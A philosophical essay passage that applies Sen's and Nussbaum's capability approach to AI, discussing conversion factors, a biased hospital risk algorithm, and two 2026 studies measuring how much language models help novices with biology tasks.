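Cycling to work is in this set only if she has a bicycle and can ride it. If she has no bicycle, she may still be able to take the bus.

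*F* looks like her abilities and *X* like her opportunities, but *F* also depends on her surroundings. Suppose a flood destroys the road. She still has the bicycle and her skill, so if cycling to work is no longer in the set, *F* must have shrunk. Conversion factors also depend on both her competence and her surroundings. For Sen's purposes this is an advantage, because a missing road and a missing skill can each deprive her of the same freedom. A government that wants to restore that freedom still has to find out which one is missing, because they need different remedies.

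### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum calls Sen's real freedoms *combined capabilities*, and separates out the part that belongs to the person. *Internal capabilities* are developed traits and abilities, such as the sewing and political skills of Vasanti, a woman from the Indian state of Gujarat whose story Nussbaum tells. A combined capability consists of internal capabilities together with social, political and economic conditions in which the person can choose to use them. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes this as "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's capacity to acquire language. (Sen uses "basic capabilities" differently, for the freedom to do the things that people need in order to survive and escape serious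 poverty.)

The distinction is useful because a society can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Many societies educate people well enough to discuss politics and then punish them for doing so. Nussbaum says that some Indian states do the opposite, letting anyone take part in politics but failing to provide the education and health care that would enable poor people to do so.

These three kinds of capability resemble higher-order, general and specific abilities, respectively, and the first two also resemble Aristotle's first and second potentiality, though none of the matches is exact.

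| Nussbaum's term | Nearest kind of ability | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capability | Higher-order ability | Basic capabilities are innate, but people can acquire higher-order abilities |
| Internal capability | General ability | Internal capabilities include health and confidence, and exclude anything outside the person |
| Combined capability | Specific ability | A combined capability need not be usable at this moment, and it includes the freedom not to act |

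Someone who has learned Spanish can pick up Portuguese more easily, so she has a higher-order ability that she wasn't born with. Nussbaum would presumably count what the Spanish speaker has learned as an internal capability. A pretrained language model's ability to learn new tasks also comes from earlier training.

Internal capabilities differ from general abilities. Fred, who does handstands but has a broken arm, keeps his general ability but lacks something internal today, because Nussbaum counts bodily health as part of a person's internal capabilities. A priest's ability to baptise is general but depends partly on social practices outside him. Nussbaum adds that people can lose an internal capability if they never get to use it, which is one reason she thinks the line between internal and combined capabilities isn't sharp. A model's weights, by contrast, don't deteriorate while the model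 isn't being used.

Combined capabilities also differ from specific abilities in two ways that make them less tied to the present moment. A citizen at home between elections has the combined capability to vote, even though she can't vote this evening. And the capability approach is mostly about general ends, such as being able to read, within which she can choose whether to read a newspaper or a street sign.

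In the capability approach, a capability also involves a choice. In Frankfurt's example, Jones had the specific ability to kill the mayor, but he was not free to do otherwise, because the device in his brain would have prevented him from backing out. For Nussbaum, "capability means opportunity to select", so Jones would not have had a capability even if he had been doing something admirable.

Nussbaum is more willing than a philosopher of action to count what a person can do with outside help. She thinks people with cognitive disabilities should have the same capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them, for example by voting on a person's behalf. The surrogate's vote wouldn't show that the person could judge the candidates, because the surrogate supplies the judgment, as the crib sheet supplies the French in the French test. But Nussbaum wants to know whether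 the person is an equal citizen, and a conscientious surrogate may help make her one.

### Value, choice and injustice

Sen is interested in the freedom to do things that people have reason to value. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them bodily health, play and control over one's environment. She argues that everyone should reach a threshold level of each, and that people who need more help to get there should receive more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes her list as one for countries to incorporate into their constitutions. On this view, a society that leaves poor children illiterate treats them unjustly, whereas giving Mele an office with no room for golf is not an injustice.

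Some philosophers object to building value into the definition of a capability. A researcher studying domestic violence, for example, may need to ask whether husbands have the capability to commit it. A neutral definition still treats a capability as a person's freedom to do or be something, whether good or bad, and we decide afterwards which capabilities a society ought to promote. This seems the better definition for anyone studying the misuse of technology, and it is consistent with Nussbaum's claim that the absence of *some* capabilities is unjust.

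A high benchmark score has none of these features. If a model repairs 90 out of 100 faulty programs, its score does not show that it has any reason to value repairing programs, or that it could have chosen to do something else. If it had repaired only 40, we would not conclude that it had suffered an injustice.

Nussbaum applies her approach to other animals as well as humans because their lives can go well or badly, so being non-human does not by itself put a model outside it. But a programming test provides no evidence about whether this is true of a model.

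The two fields also have different reasons for measuring capabilities. An AI evaluator usually tries to elicit a model's best performance. Nussbaum rejects the common practice in economics of valuing a set of options by the best use someone could make of it. She thinks having options is valuable in itself, so a person who loses several good ones has lost something even if their favourite remains.

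### What "more capable AI" leaves open

When AI evaluators call a model more capable, they usually mean that it would succeed at more tasks, or harder ones, given suitable tools and instructions. This leaves aside whether the model has those tools in a particular deployment and whether anyone benefits. Sen's use of "capability" includes opportunity, and the opportunity belongs to a person. We therefore can't infer anything about what people are able to do or be from the fact that AI has become more capable.

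Suppose a new model repairs nine programs in ten where its predecessor repaired six. The owner of the invoice firm may be able to get home earlier. A rival who can't afford the new model gains nothing, and a programmer who loses his job to it may end up with fewer real freedoms. People's capabilities can also grow while the models stay the same, for instance if a public library offers free access to one.

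Even contextual capability, as Sharkey and colleagues propose it, doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the opportunity it includes is the system's. Connecting a model to the firm's bank account increases the model's contextual capabilities but may leave the owner with less control over her money.

Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, use "capabilities" both for what AI models can do and in Nussbaum's sense. They warn that models can develop "emergent, privacy-intrusive capabilities". For example, researchers found that models trained to search for objects in law enforcement settings had acquired an unintended ability to re-identify people. They also use Nussbaum's ten capabilities as a standard for protecting human dignity under the EU's AI Act, asking whether an AI system's surroundings allow people to reach the threshold for each capability. They judge that the practice violates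 dignity if this is impossible, and treat the risk as high if it is difficult but someone could remedy the problem. The context makes their meaning clear, but if a summary said only that a system "expands capabilities", readers couldn't tell whether that was a danger or a benefit. It would be clearer to say whose capabilities they are.

### A medical algorithm and a meal service

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) use the approach to examine the design of AI tools, mainly in medicine. They first ask which of a person's capabilities a tool is supposed to expand. They then ask which conversion factors its users would need to benefit, and how the developers took those factors into account.

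Their main example is an algorithm that American health care providers used to identify high-risk patients. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used past health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. This makes some sense for people who can get care, since sicker people tend to spend more. But a person with no insurance, or no clinic nearby, may be very ill and spend little. Ratti and Graves conclude that the developers assumed all patients had similar access to care, which is a conversion factor. The tool could therefore expand the health capability of people who already had access while missing those who didn't.

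They also imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select patients from their medical records. Frozen meals are little use to someone without a freezer or a microwave. If the developers discard messy scanned records because processing them is expensive, they may exclude patients from poorer areas. A missing test result might mean a patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice, or carefully monitored her blood sugar at home without reporting it. A developer who fills the gap with an average value would treat all these patients alike.

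Ratti and Graves consider the objection that their capability-based approach is no easier to apply than the general principles it is meant to replace. Developers already struggle to decide whether an algorithm respects "autonomy" or "justice", and asking whether it restricts someone's capabilities seems just as vague, with more theory to learn. Ratti and Graves reply that conversion factors make the question concrete, because developers can check whether a design assumes that patients have insurance, transport or a freezer. They propose an internal audit in which developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists discuss the results with the developers.

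I think the reply explains what to look for better than it explains what to do next. Someone who had asked which patients could turn illness into medical bills might have spotted the problem with the risk algorithm before anyone used it. But if the meal service can afford to help either more people or people who are harder to reach, a list of conversion factors won't determine which it should choose. Nussbaum's thresholds might help, but Ratti and Graves admit that it isn't clear where they lie. Their meal service is also hypothetical, so it doesn't show whether real auditors would find problems that developers had missed.

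### Novices with language models

Conversion factors also help explain why a model's score is a poor guide to what people can do with it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models might make dangerous work easier by giving the models to people with little experience of biology. Neither study uses Sen's framework, so I am the one applying conversion factors to their results.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 153 novices over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

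The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

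*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on work done at a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with access did better than the control group on seven of eight benchmarks. The paper describes the aided novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but this appears to be a ratio of odds, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%.

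The models often did better still without the novices. On LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and aided novices 42.2%. Humanity's Last Exam was among the exceptions, with aided novices scoring 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%, but a few participants had found the questions online, which may have inflated the novices' score.

If the model is a resource, like the bicycle, the gap on LAB-Bench suggests that novices were converting it poorly. Someone who submitted the answers of a model that scored 60.5% would have got the same score. Some novices must have asked less useful questions, relied on weaker models or rejected correct answers. Knowing how to question a model and when to trust it are personal conversion factors, which a benchmark that tests the model alone does not measure.

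In the laboratory, novices also had to carry out the work by hand. Hong and colleagues report that heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task they tested for this, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. But novices' difficulty converting the models' help into results can't be the whole explanation, because the models often made mistakes on one of the tasks.

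Both studies used models available in 2025, so neither measures how much difference current models would make. The laboratory trial also gave everyone a fully equipped workplace and a stock of materials. These are environmental conversion factors that most novices would not have at home, however good their model was.
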